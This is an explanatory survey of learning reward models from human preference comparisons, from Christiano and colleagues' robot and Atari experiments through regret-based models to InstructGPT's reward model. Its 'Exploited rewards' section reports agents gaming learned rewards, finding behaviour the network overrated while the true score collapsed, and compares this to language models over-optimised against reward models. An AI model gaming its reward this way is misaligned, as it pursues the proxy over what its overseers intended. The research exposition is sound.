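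Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs of clips to ask about by training an *ensemble* of three reward networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three predictions varied most, which is a rough version of choosing by information gain. Suppose the networks give clip 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in one pair, and 0.5 each in another. Sadigh's volume removal would score the two pairs equally, because the average is 0.5 in both. The ensemble method selects the first pair, where an answer would give about 0.35 bits of information about which network is right, while an answer on the second would give none.

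Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues found that it made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random questions and slowed training. However, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated raters, got higher returns from ensemble disagreement than from random questions on a simulated four-legged robot. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) still uses an ensemble of three networks.

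The ensemble also supplies the reward, which is the average of the three networks' outputs after each has been *normalised*, that is, shifted and rescaled to a fixed mean and spread. The shift could change the best policy only if episodes varied in length. Christiano and colleagues had removed this variation, for example by no longer ending an episode when the robot fell, because an early ending reveals part of the task. Rescaling does not change the best policy either, but it discards information from the comparisons about how consistent the raters were. Its purpose is to keep rewards at a suitable size, since Ibarz and colleagues, who chose a standard deviation of 0.05 by trial, describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the size of rewards.

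### Raters who sometimes answer at random

Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes die out as the gap between two scores grows. Real raters press the wrong key now and then however easy the question is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers are right by luck, so the formula, as Ibarz and colleagues write it, becomes

$$P_e = 0.9\,P + 0.05,$$

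which stays between 0.05 and 0.95.

If a rater accidentally picks the worse clip in a pair with a gap of 8, the loss in the plain model is 8.0 and its derivative with respect to the gap is almost exactly 1, the maximum for any answer. With the random-answer term, the loss is 3.0 and the derivative is 0.006, so the mistake hardly affects the scores.

A constant error rate would also contradict the plain model. Suppose A is clearly better than B, B is clearly better than C, and the rater errs once in twenty comparisons. The rater then picks A over B, and B over C, 95% of the time. Under the plain model the gaps add up, so the rater should pick A over C 99.7% of the time, but the actual rate is still 95%. The corrected formula can fit all three results as closely as desired if the gaps are made large enough.

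The 2017 paper's ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) don't isolate this term, and later evidence is indirect. Ibarz and colleagues kept the term and measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their human raters, so the assumed 5% was on the low side. When they gave simulated raters similar error rates, scores in most games fell little, but scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, fell badly. Lee and colleagues left the term out and often got poor results when a simulated rater flipped 10% of its answers. The two sets of experiments used different tasks and algorithms, so the contrast is only suggestive.

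### Results against the hidden reward

Christiano and colleagues hid each task's own reward during training and used it afterwards to grade the policy. They used eight robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "ant" walk, and seven Atari games. Most of the raters were contractors who had read short instructions for the task. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and each experiment took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. In other runs, the raters were replaced by an *oracle*, a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

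With 700 comparisons, the robots performed almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the oracle, they performed slightly better than those robots, perhaps because the learned reward also credited moments that usually lead to reward, which gives the policy earlier guidance. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. On the ant task, human answers worked clearly better than the oracle's, apparently because raters were told to favour clips in which the ant stood upright.

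The games were harder. Human raters gave 5,500 comparisons per game, which usually worked about as well as the same number of oracle answers or slightly worse, and often matched a run with 40% fewer oracle answers. In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 oracle answers were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score, but in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* training on oracle answers never matched it. With human raters, the agent failed to beat the first level of *Q\*bert*, where short clips can be confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, training with human raters worked better than training on the true score, because a randomly exploring agent rarely overtakes another car and the raters rewarded any progress towards doing so. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between people and the oracle mean little.

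In the best-known result, which has no hidden reward to compare with, the one-legged robot Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in *Enduro* learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

### What the ablations found

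Christiano and colleagues removed one component at a time, using an oracle to answer the comparisons throughout. The most informative failure came from collecting all the comparisons at the start. The reward network then captured only part of the true reward, and the policy learned to maximize that part. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

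Using single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks also lowered performance considerably. Raters took longer to judge clips, but for short clips the time did not grow in proportion to length, because raters needed a while to understand even the shortest one. Christiano and colleagues found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and chose the shortest length beyond which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

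One ablation replaced comparisons with *score targets*. The oracle reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict it by minimising squared error. An exact total contains far more information than a choice between two clips, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the widely varying size of the rewards. If three clips have totals of 1, 2 and 100, a 10% error on the largest adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for the other two adds only 2, so training mainly reduces the error on the largest. In the games, where they reduced every reward to roughly its sign, neither method was consistently better.

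This ablation does not show how well people's ratings would have worked, because the oracle's scores had no noise. The researchers preferred comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Comparisons from the oracle, or from any rater who makes no errors, give the order of the clips but not how far apart their rewards are. Ibarz and colleagues note that to learn those gaps, the model then has to happen upon clips with rewards in between.

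### Is a clip worth the sum of its moments?

Partial return is less restrictive than it may seem, because the network can learn a nonlinear reward for each moment. In one of the robot tasks, an arm had to reach a dot. Under the instructions, being near the dot for half the clip and far from it for the other half was worse than staying at a middling distance. If the reward is minus the distance, the rewards for distances of 0, 0, 2, 2 and of 1, 1, 1, 1 both total −4. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the totals are −8 and −4, which agrees with the instructions.

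Even with a nonlinear network, summing the rewards for each moment gives two clips the same total if they contain the same moments in a different order. A hypothetical example is a pair of four-step clips from *Pong* with the scoreboard blacked out, as it was in the experiments.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | loses a point (−1) | rally (0) | rally (0) | wins a point (+1) | 0 |
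| Clip B | wins a point (+1) | rally (0) | rally (0) | loses a point (−1) | 0 |

The model gives each clip a probability of 0.5, whatever the four numbers are, because both totals add up the same four. Many people would prefer A because it ends well. If 80% of raters do, the model can only treat their agreement as noise, however many ratings it is trained on.

This form assumes *additivity*, meaning that each moment contributes its reward regardless of the other moments and of its place in the clip. It also assumes *no memory* (called the "Markovian" property), meaning that the reward of a moment depends only on that moment. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their formula assumes the rater is indifferent to when things happen, and suggest a discount factor as a reasonable alternative.

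The instructions also pushed raters towards the formula. Contractors were told to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and in the games to disregard how the agent had got into its situation. This discourages a rater from marking a clip down because the robot is about to fall over as it ends. The close match between human and oracle results is therefore evidence that partial return fits the judgements of people who have been asked to judge by it, on tasks whose true reward is itself a sum.

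Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this kind of influence directly. In a simple delivery game, they showed some participants each clip's partial return and taught others to calculate it. Both groups' choices fitted partial return significantly better than those of participants given no such help, and the effect of the teaching carried over to a second game with different rewards. Displaying the totals generally led to better learned reward functions, but the choices of participants taught to calculate them produced comparatively poor ones. The paper also cites earlier findings by Knox and others that, without such help, people's choices fit regret better than partial return.

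### A weighted sum with memory

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, gave up both assumptions. Their score for a clip is

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to moment $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, computes both. The weights add up to one, so the score is a weighted average, and making a clip longer with more of the same does not by itself raise the model's confidence. The difference of the two scores then goes through the usual logistic function.

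The model can account for a preference for clip A through its weights or its rewards. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, A scores 0.6 and B scores −0.6, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is 77%. Alternatively, the model can give a lower reward for losing a point after a point won than at the start of a clip. The difference matters for training because Kim and colleagues train the policy on $\hat r_t$ alone, without the weights. If the weights account for the whole preference, the policy still gets +1 and −1, and A and B again have the same total reward. The preference can change the policy's behaviour only through the history-dependent rewards.

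They compared their model with a sum of memoryless rewards and with an unweighted sum of rewards that depend on history, using the same human comparisons for all three. The policies learned from fixed collections of recorded runs. The figures are average scores for a simulated ant navigating mazes and for robot locomotion, and percentage success rates for a robot arm.

| Reward | Maze navigation | Locomotion | Robot arm |
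|---|---|---|---|
| True task reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Memoryless, plain sum | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| With memory, plain sum | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| With memory, weighted sum | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

The gain is largest in the mazes, where a rater pays attention to the ant's direction. The learned weights rose sharply at events such as a decisive turn or the ant flipping over. Kim and colleagues also used 300 comparisons to train Hopper to do a double backflip. The memoryless reward failed at this task, presumably because a single moment doesn't show whether Hopper is in its first rotation or its second.

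These results do not settle how people judge clips. The raters were the researchers, and some scores varied widely between runs. The new model also did well with a simulated rater that judged strictly by the plain sum, for which the old formula was correct, so part of its advantage must come from the network or from a reward that is easier to learn from, rather than from a more accurate account of how people judge. The human raters' disagreement with that simulated rater about the same clips is better evidence of how people judge. Kim and colleagues describe it as quite high on all tasks, and warn that tests with simulated raters can mislead.

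### Simulated raters with human faults

Lee and colleagues had built B-Pref two years earlier to make simulated raters more realistic. Their program starts from a rater who always picks the clip with the larger sum of rewards and adds one fault at a time. One rater chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, and another flips a tenth of its answers. A third skips the question if neither clip reaches a minimum total, and a fourth declares a tie if the totals are close. A fifth, short-sighted rater multiplies the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $\gamma^{H-t}$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the first step of a 25-step clip counts 8% as much as the last. That rater does prefer clip A in the *Pong* example, by 0.27 to −0.27.

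On two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, existing methods coped well with raters who skipped questions or declared ties. On the four-legged robot, such raters even produced better results than raters who answered every question, which would make sense if forced choices between nearly equal clips teach the network distinctions that do not matter. Wrong answers did much more harm. Later work reused these simulated raters, including *RIME* (2024), which studies noisy answers. But every rater in B-Pref scores clips by summing memoryless rewards, with or without a discount, so the benchmark can test whether a method works with careless raters but not whether it works with raters who remember the start of a clip when judging its end.

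### Exploited rewards

Even a reward model that fits its comparisons well can give high reward to bad behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from successful Atari runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. Although the networks were already good, the results were never significantly better than when agent and network learned together, and they were much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the network overrated. When raters kept giving feedback during training, they soon saw such behaviour in the clips and marked it down, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation. Language models show the same pattern when they are optimised too strongly against a fixed reward model.

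Human raters also introduced errors. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about points, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. Summing rewards encourages this, because each hit adds to the total regardless of what happened before it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raters punished deaths, which did not lower the true score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which an agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this led agents to get stuck repeating the same behaviour around the rewarded spots instead of exploring.

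### The same assumptions in 2025 and 2026

Partial return is still the usual choice in robot control. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing questions and guiding exploration, assumes that the summed reward determines the rater's choice. *Residual Reward Models* keeps the Bradley–Terry form and adds a learned correction to a reward known in advance. Researchers who question summing the rewards have mostly worked on how a clip ends.

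Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, add the future to the score. Their raters judge an $L$-step clip by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{t-1} r_t + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the rater's rough estimate of the return from the last action onwards if the policy on screen continues. Suppose that the reward is minus the distance to a goal. A robot that approaches through distances 4, 3, 2, 1 and one that retreats through 1, 2, 3, 4 both have a partial return of −10. If each then heads straight for the goal, one step at a time, the first has no further cost and the second pays another 6. Without discounting, the scores are −10 and −16, and the approaching robot wins almost every comparison. This assumes that raters can predict how the policy will carry on, which is easier to believe of a steady walker than of an agent in the middle of its training. SP3O trains the policy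 directly from these comparisons and fits no reward model, so it changes the assumption about people without keeping the network that Christiano and colleagues fitted.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing complete trajectories that begin and end in the same state. If the outcomes of actions are certain, partial return and the main alternatives to it then predict the same choices. However, preferences between long trajectories provide less information about which moments led to them.

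Work on memory starts from Kim and colleagues' position that human preferences often depend on what came earlier. *PrefMoE* (2026) shares this view and also objects to the assumption that all the answers come from one consistent source. It combines several expert networks so that different criteria can coexist. *RLAF* (2025) learns rewards for tasks with steps in a set order. A small state machine that tracks completed steps supplies the comparisons, so the paper's good results show what a network can learn, not how people judge.

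The *peak–end rule* from psychology is a more specific alternative to equal weights. Under this rule, which *PREFAB* (2026) uses to model emotions, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies a related idea to people who step in to correct a robot. It assumes that the robot's behaviour seems to improve up to some peak and then gets worse until the person intervenes. Nobody marks the peak, so the method alternates between guessing where it was in each run and fitting a value function to the comparisons that follow from the guess. The paper also considers the simpler hypothesis that the behaviour only gets worse as the correction approaches.

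## Judging decisions instead of outcomes in the delivery game

The partial return of a clip does not depend on how good the situation is when the clip begins or ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape, which loses it some reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, though few people would judge its driving to be better. The paper proposes that people judge the decisions in a clip by their *regret*, which is how far they fall short of the best decisions available.

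### Start value, partial return and end value

The regret of a single action is the return it gives up, assuming perfect play afterwards. It equals the optimal advantage with the sign reversed. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

where the stars mark values under an optimal policy. Regret is zero if every action in the clip is optimal, and positive otherwise. The link function is still logistic, but lower regret is better:

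$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1).$$

If the outcome of every action is certain, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward plus the value of the next state. The regret of a two-step clip is then

$$\big[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\big] = V^*(s_0) - (r_0 + r_1) - V^*(s_2).$$

The value of the middle state cancels, as do the values of all intermediate states in a clip of any length. Regret is therefore the start state's value minus the partial return minus the end state's value.

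Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is four steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it.

| Clip | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −4 | −2 | −6 | 4 |

The partial return model gives each clip a probability of 0.5. The regret model gives the first clip a probability of $\sigma(4)$, or 0.98.

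If outcomes are certain, the two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the start values cancel and both end values are zero. The choice of model matters for clips that start or stop partway through a task, and for tasks that involve luck.

### What unlimited comparisons can reveal

A preference model is identifiable if unlimited comparisons from raters who follow it exactly are enough to determine a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues also proved that the regret model is identifiable and gave several cases in which the partial return model is not.

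In one case, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should take it only in the first case. With either prize, a flawless rater who judges by partial return prefers a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two prizes.

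A rater who judges by regret ignores luck. With a prize of 11, the gamble has zero regret whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5, so the rater prefers the gamble. With a prize of 9, the rater prefers the safe action, because it has zero regret and the gamble has a regret of 0.5.

In theory, random errors would reveal the size of the gaps, but a rater who judges by partial return would rarely make them in this example. Such a rater would pick the safe action over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons with a prize of 11 and once in 8,000 with a prize of 9. Under the regret model, the rater would pick the gamble over the safe action 62% of the time with the larger prize and 38% with the smaller one, a difference that a few dozen answers would reveal. The researchers tested a similar problem in ten simulated grids with risky squares that paid 1,000 or −50 with equal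 probability. After 3,000 noisy comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy in all ten grids, and the partial return model in none.

The partial return model can also fail when no luck is involved. Suppose a shortcut has a reward of −3 and a detour takes two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, and worse if each has a reward of −2. Either way, one step of the detour beats the shortcut in a comparison of one-step clips, so a flawless rater gives the same answers whether the whole detour is better or worse.

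Another failure remains even if raters make errors, because comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine a constant added to every step's reward. In the task where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, adding 2 to every step's reward leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. However, each step then gives a reward of 1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

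Christiano and colleagues had made every episode equally long. Knox and colleagues instead treated a finished task as a state that the agent never leaves, fixed the reward there at zero, and included clips in which the task ends early. If the task ends after the first step of a three-step clip, the clip contains one unknown reward and two zeros. A constant added to every unknown reward then no longer cancels when a rater compares that clip with one in which the task runs longer. The remedy assumes that raters attach no value to the time after the task, which would be wrong if finishing early freed a robot for other useful work.

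If people judge clips by regret, unlimited comparisons provide enough information to construct the best policies. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the comparisons reveal which clips rank highest, and those clips contain every optimal action in every state. This proof holds whether or not the answers contain errors. It is a reason to want people to judge by regret, but it doesn't show that they do.

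### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out how people judge, the researchers built a game in which a van drives across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either event ends the game. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares also have a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1.

Participants came from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They learned the rewards as dollar amounts, played practice rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers discarded the answers of people who did badly on a test of the rules or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 of 143 participants, with 1,812 comparisons.

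The table shows each model's average loss on comparisons that were not used to fit it. The last column converts this loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers participants gave.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 | 0.58 |

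Regret fits the answers modestly better than partial return, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the difference would probably be smaller for clips taken at random from ordinary training.

The fitted weights in the last row are a more direct test of what people attended to. When the weight on partial return is scaled to 1, the end value has a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53, whereas the regret model requires 1 and −1. Participants therefore gave the end of a clip almost the full weight that the model requires, but gave the start only about half. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to favour the clip in which the van's situation improved more.

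On the same data, adding the random-answer term from Christiano and colleagues' link function made no difference to any model's loss. This may be because the least careful participants had already been removed.

Learning a reward is harder with the regret model because regret depends on the best policy, which changes whenever the reward does. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the game again after every update. Their reward was a weighted sum of six features, so they calculated in advance the feature totals that each of 70 policies could expect from every square. Multiplying these totals by the current weights gives each policy's value, and the highest value approximates the optimal one.

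They divided the human comparisons into sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each set and planned a policy for it. They called a policy near-optimal if it got more than 90% of the way from random play to perfect play. With sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model did. With sets of 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, and the regret model's policies usually had a slightly higher average return.

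This near-tie depended on a second round of data collection. With only the 1,437 comparisons from the first round, the partial return model produced a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999. The researchers then collected more pairs specifically to help the partial return model, including clips that end early. When they left out only the early endings, the score fell back to −12.7. The undetermined constant therefore caused the low score, which is not evidence about how people judge. The modest difference in loss is a better guide to that.

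### What a rater would have to know

The human evidence comes from one small game whose exact rewards the participants had learned. Raters in real projects use their own idea of what is good, and no one has a true reward to check it against. The optimal values would also be harder to approximate in larger tasks. Even in the grid, fitting with regret was slower and the loss fluctuated during training.

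The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour. The delivery game partly tested this assumption, because its designers made bad moves easy to spot and the best route hard to work out. But a novice watching two strong chess players could not tell how far a move fell short of the best one. Assmus and colleagues object that raters may not know the optimal policy, so their formula only requires raters to guess how the policy on screen will continue.

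Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, combine the two ideas. They define the regret of a step as

$$V^{*}(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the behaviour. The rater compares the best result possible from this point with the result to expect if the same policy carries on. They apply this to language models that solve mathematical problems in steps. Suppose a model writes a correct first line but usually makes a mistake in the second. The first line has zero regret in the version by Knox and colleagues, but positive regret in this one. Raters would then need to estimate both the best possible continuation and the policy's likely mistakes, which is at least as demanding as the original assumption.

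### An advantage mistaken for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on partial return work as well as they do, even if people judge by regret. A network whose outputs are summed over a clip can represent any score for a state and action. If raters' choices depend on summed optimal advantages, the network that best fits those choices has learned the optimal advantage. Engineers then treat its output as a reward and train a policy to maximise its sum.

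With exact advantages, this mistake doesn't harm the resulting policy. In the earlier example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. The best action in every state scores 0, so the highest possible total is 0, and a policy can reach it only by always choosing a best action. Training may even be faster than with the true reward, because a bad move lowers the score immediately instead of several steps later, and agents in simulations did learn faster from the learned advantages. However, the agent needs no further training, since it could pick the highest-scoring action in each state. Contrastive preference learning also goes directly from regret-based comparisons to a policy.

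Errors in the learned advantages can make the mistake serious. Suppose the undetermined constant makes all the network's scores 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. An agent that picks the higher score in each state still walks to the goal. But an agent that maximises the total score gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it can repeat this forever and never reach the goal.

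The researchers predicted that the total score over the best such *loop*, a path that returns to its starting state, determines which agent does better. A positive total keeps an agent going when it should finish, and a negative total pushes it to finish too early. In 1,080 simulated runs, the two ways of using the scores led to different performance in 75, and the prediction was right in 73 of those. Adding clips that end early moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

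These experiments show that fitting partial return to comparisons from a rater who judges by regret can still work. All the comparisons came from a simulated rater, so the experiments do not show that networks learn an advantage from human raters. The 2022 simulations by Knox and colleagues suggest that the opposite mistake, fitting the regret model to comparisons based on partial return, gives poorer results.

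### Teaching raters to follow the model

A designer can also change how people judge so that their judgments fit the model. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move participants towards either partial return or regret. The table compares each group with participants who received no such guidance. "Better rewards" means the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies more often.

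| What the researchers changed | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the number for each clip | Closer fit, better rewards | Closer fit, better rewards |
| Taught people to calculate it | Closer fit, worse rewards | Closer fit, better rewards |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | Closer fit, better rewards | No clear change in fit, better rewards |
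| Reworded the question | Slightly closer fit, better rewards | No significant change in fit, better rewards |

The researchers attribute the worse rewards in the second row to the identifiability problems of partial return, which remain even if raters apply the formula correctly. Getting people to conform to a preference model is useful only if the comparisons it produces contain the information the designer needs.

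Participants who had learned to calculate regret did not apply it more closely than untrained participants in a new game about a spaceship. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired them, and they did report more trouble focusing than those who had learned partial return. They also had less room to improve, because untrained participants already fitted regret better than participants trained in partial return fitted partial return.

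Rewording the question is the easiest of these changes. One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" Only the first rewording shifted people's choices significantly towards its target, and each group had just nine people. Showing the numbers had clear effects in groups of around 40, but this is impossible in a real project because it requires the true reward.

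Another experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random exit. When outcomes depend on luck, regret differs from the *change in expected return*, which is the partial return plus the end value minus the start value. For example, in the gamble with a prize of 11, a win changes the expected return by 10.5 and a loss changes it by −10.5, though both have zero regret. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would judge by the change in expected return. Their choices shifted significantly towards regret instead. With ten people in each group, the effect may not be reliable, but designers still cannot assume that a question will have the effect they intended.

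Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately collect more than one kind of comparison. A system can learn that winning a lottery is better than losing it from people who judge outcomes, and learn not to buy the ticket from people who judge decisions.

### When a whole answer counts as one step

These differences mostly disappear in the usual training of chatbots, where raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Here each clip is a single action, the choice of a whole answer. (The language model still writes the answer token by token, but the rater judges the result.) For a prompt $x$ and answers A and B, the difference in regret is

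$$\big[V^*(x) - Q^*(x,B)\big] - \big[V^*(x) - Q^*(x,A)\big] = Q^*(x,A) - Q^*(x,B).$$

The value of the prompt cancels. If the conversation ends with the answer, there is no later reward, so $Q^*$ is the reward of the answer. The difference is then $r_A - r_B$, and the regret and partial return models give the same probability for every comparison.

In a longer conversation, what a rater's choice means can still depend on the model. Suppose a user asks a vague question. A guess has a reward of 0.5 now and leads to another 0.3 later, while a request for clarification has a reward of 0.2 now and leads to another 0.9 later. A rater who considers only the current turn prefers the guess 57% of the time. A rater who looks ahead compares totals of 0.8 for the guess and 1.1 for the request, and prefers the request 57% of the time.

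The usual training procedure then favours the answer with the highest score and ignores later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward for the current turn only. Under partial return, comparisons of single actions cannot show which discount factor is right, because it has no effect on a one-step sum. If raters judge by regret, however, the score already reflects what an answer leads to, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is right even in a long conversation. Engineers can run the same code under either interpretation, but they would have to choose between the two if they wanted to add up scores over several turns or if raters began to compare whole stretches of conversation.

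## One score for a whole answer in summarisation and InstructGPT

Most reward models for chatbots give a single score to a complete answer. OpenAI researchers developed this form in three projects. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues focused on summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to instructions of all kinds and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

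### From predicting words to giving a score

The last layer of a language model turns the list of numbers that represents the text so far into a score for every token that might come next. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the list has 1,280 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. To make a reward model, engineers replace the last layer with a *scalar head*, which multiplies each of the 1,280 numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

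$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y).$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the list at the final token of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. These models process text from left to right, so only the list at the final token depends on the whole answer. The weights $w$ start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

The formula is again Sadigh's weighted sum, but the network learns the features. Starting from a language model matters because the comparisons are so sparse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models were compared 1.7 million times. Each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate its score directly. An answer in a reward model's training data often appears in only one comparison, so the network has to estimate its score from the text.

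### Best of four, pairs and rankings

The three projects used the same kind of head but collected different feedback.

| | Stories and summaries (2019) | Reddit summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's task | Pick the best of four | Pick the better of two | Rank four to nine |
| Parameters in the reward model | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 6 billion |
| Feedback | 5,000 choices for a style, 60,000 for summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
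| Agreement | Raters with researchers: 38% on style, 46% on Reddit summaries (chance is 25%) | Raters with researchers: 77% (chance is 50%) | Raters with each other: 73% (chance is 50%) |

Ziegler and colleagues modelled a rater's choice of the best of four answers as the first step of the Plackett–Luce model. They showed four answers at once so that raters needed to read the prompt only once. They had also tried asking for absolute scores, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently. Stiennon and colleagues returned to comparing pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, and put more effort into working with raters, through detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback.

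Ranking answers provides much more information than choosing the best one, for the same amount of reading. A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit and a choice among four at most 2, while a full ranking of nine carries up to 18.5. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its pairs instead of using the Plackett–Luce formula. A ranking of $K$ answers gave $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers gave 6 and nine gave 36.

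The InstructGPT paper reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when all the comparisons were shuffled into one dataset. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. After shuffling, the network could update its parameters on the same answer up to eight separate times, so it could memorise the answer instead of learning what made it good. Keeping all comparisons from one prompt in the same batch solved this. The network then scores each answer once, uses the nine scores for all 36 comparisons and makes a single update. This took less computation and gave much better accuracy on held-out data. The paper also divides the loss by the number of pairs, since otherwise a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

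Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

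*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* tested whether the InstructGPT reward model had merely learned the habits of particular raters. It divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which raters agreed with each other. How much a model could improve on them depends on how the raters' disagreements were spread across pairs. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, no model could get more than about 73% right. If they split 84 to 16 on every pair, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time.

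### One action, one reader, one scale

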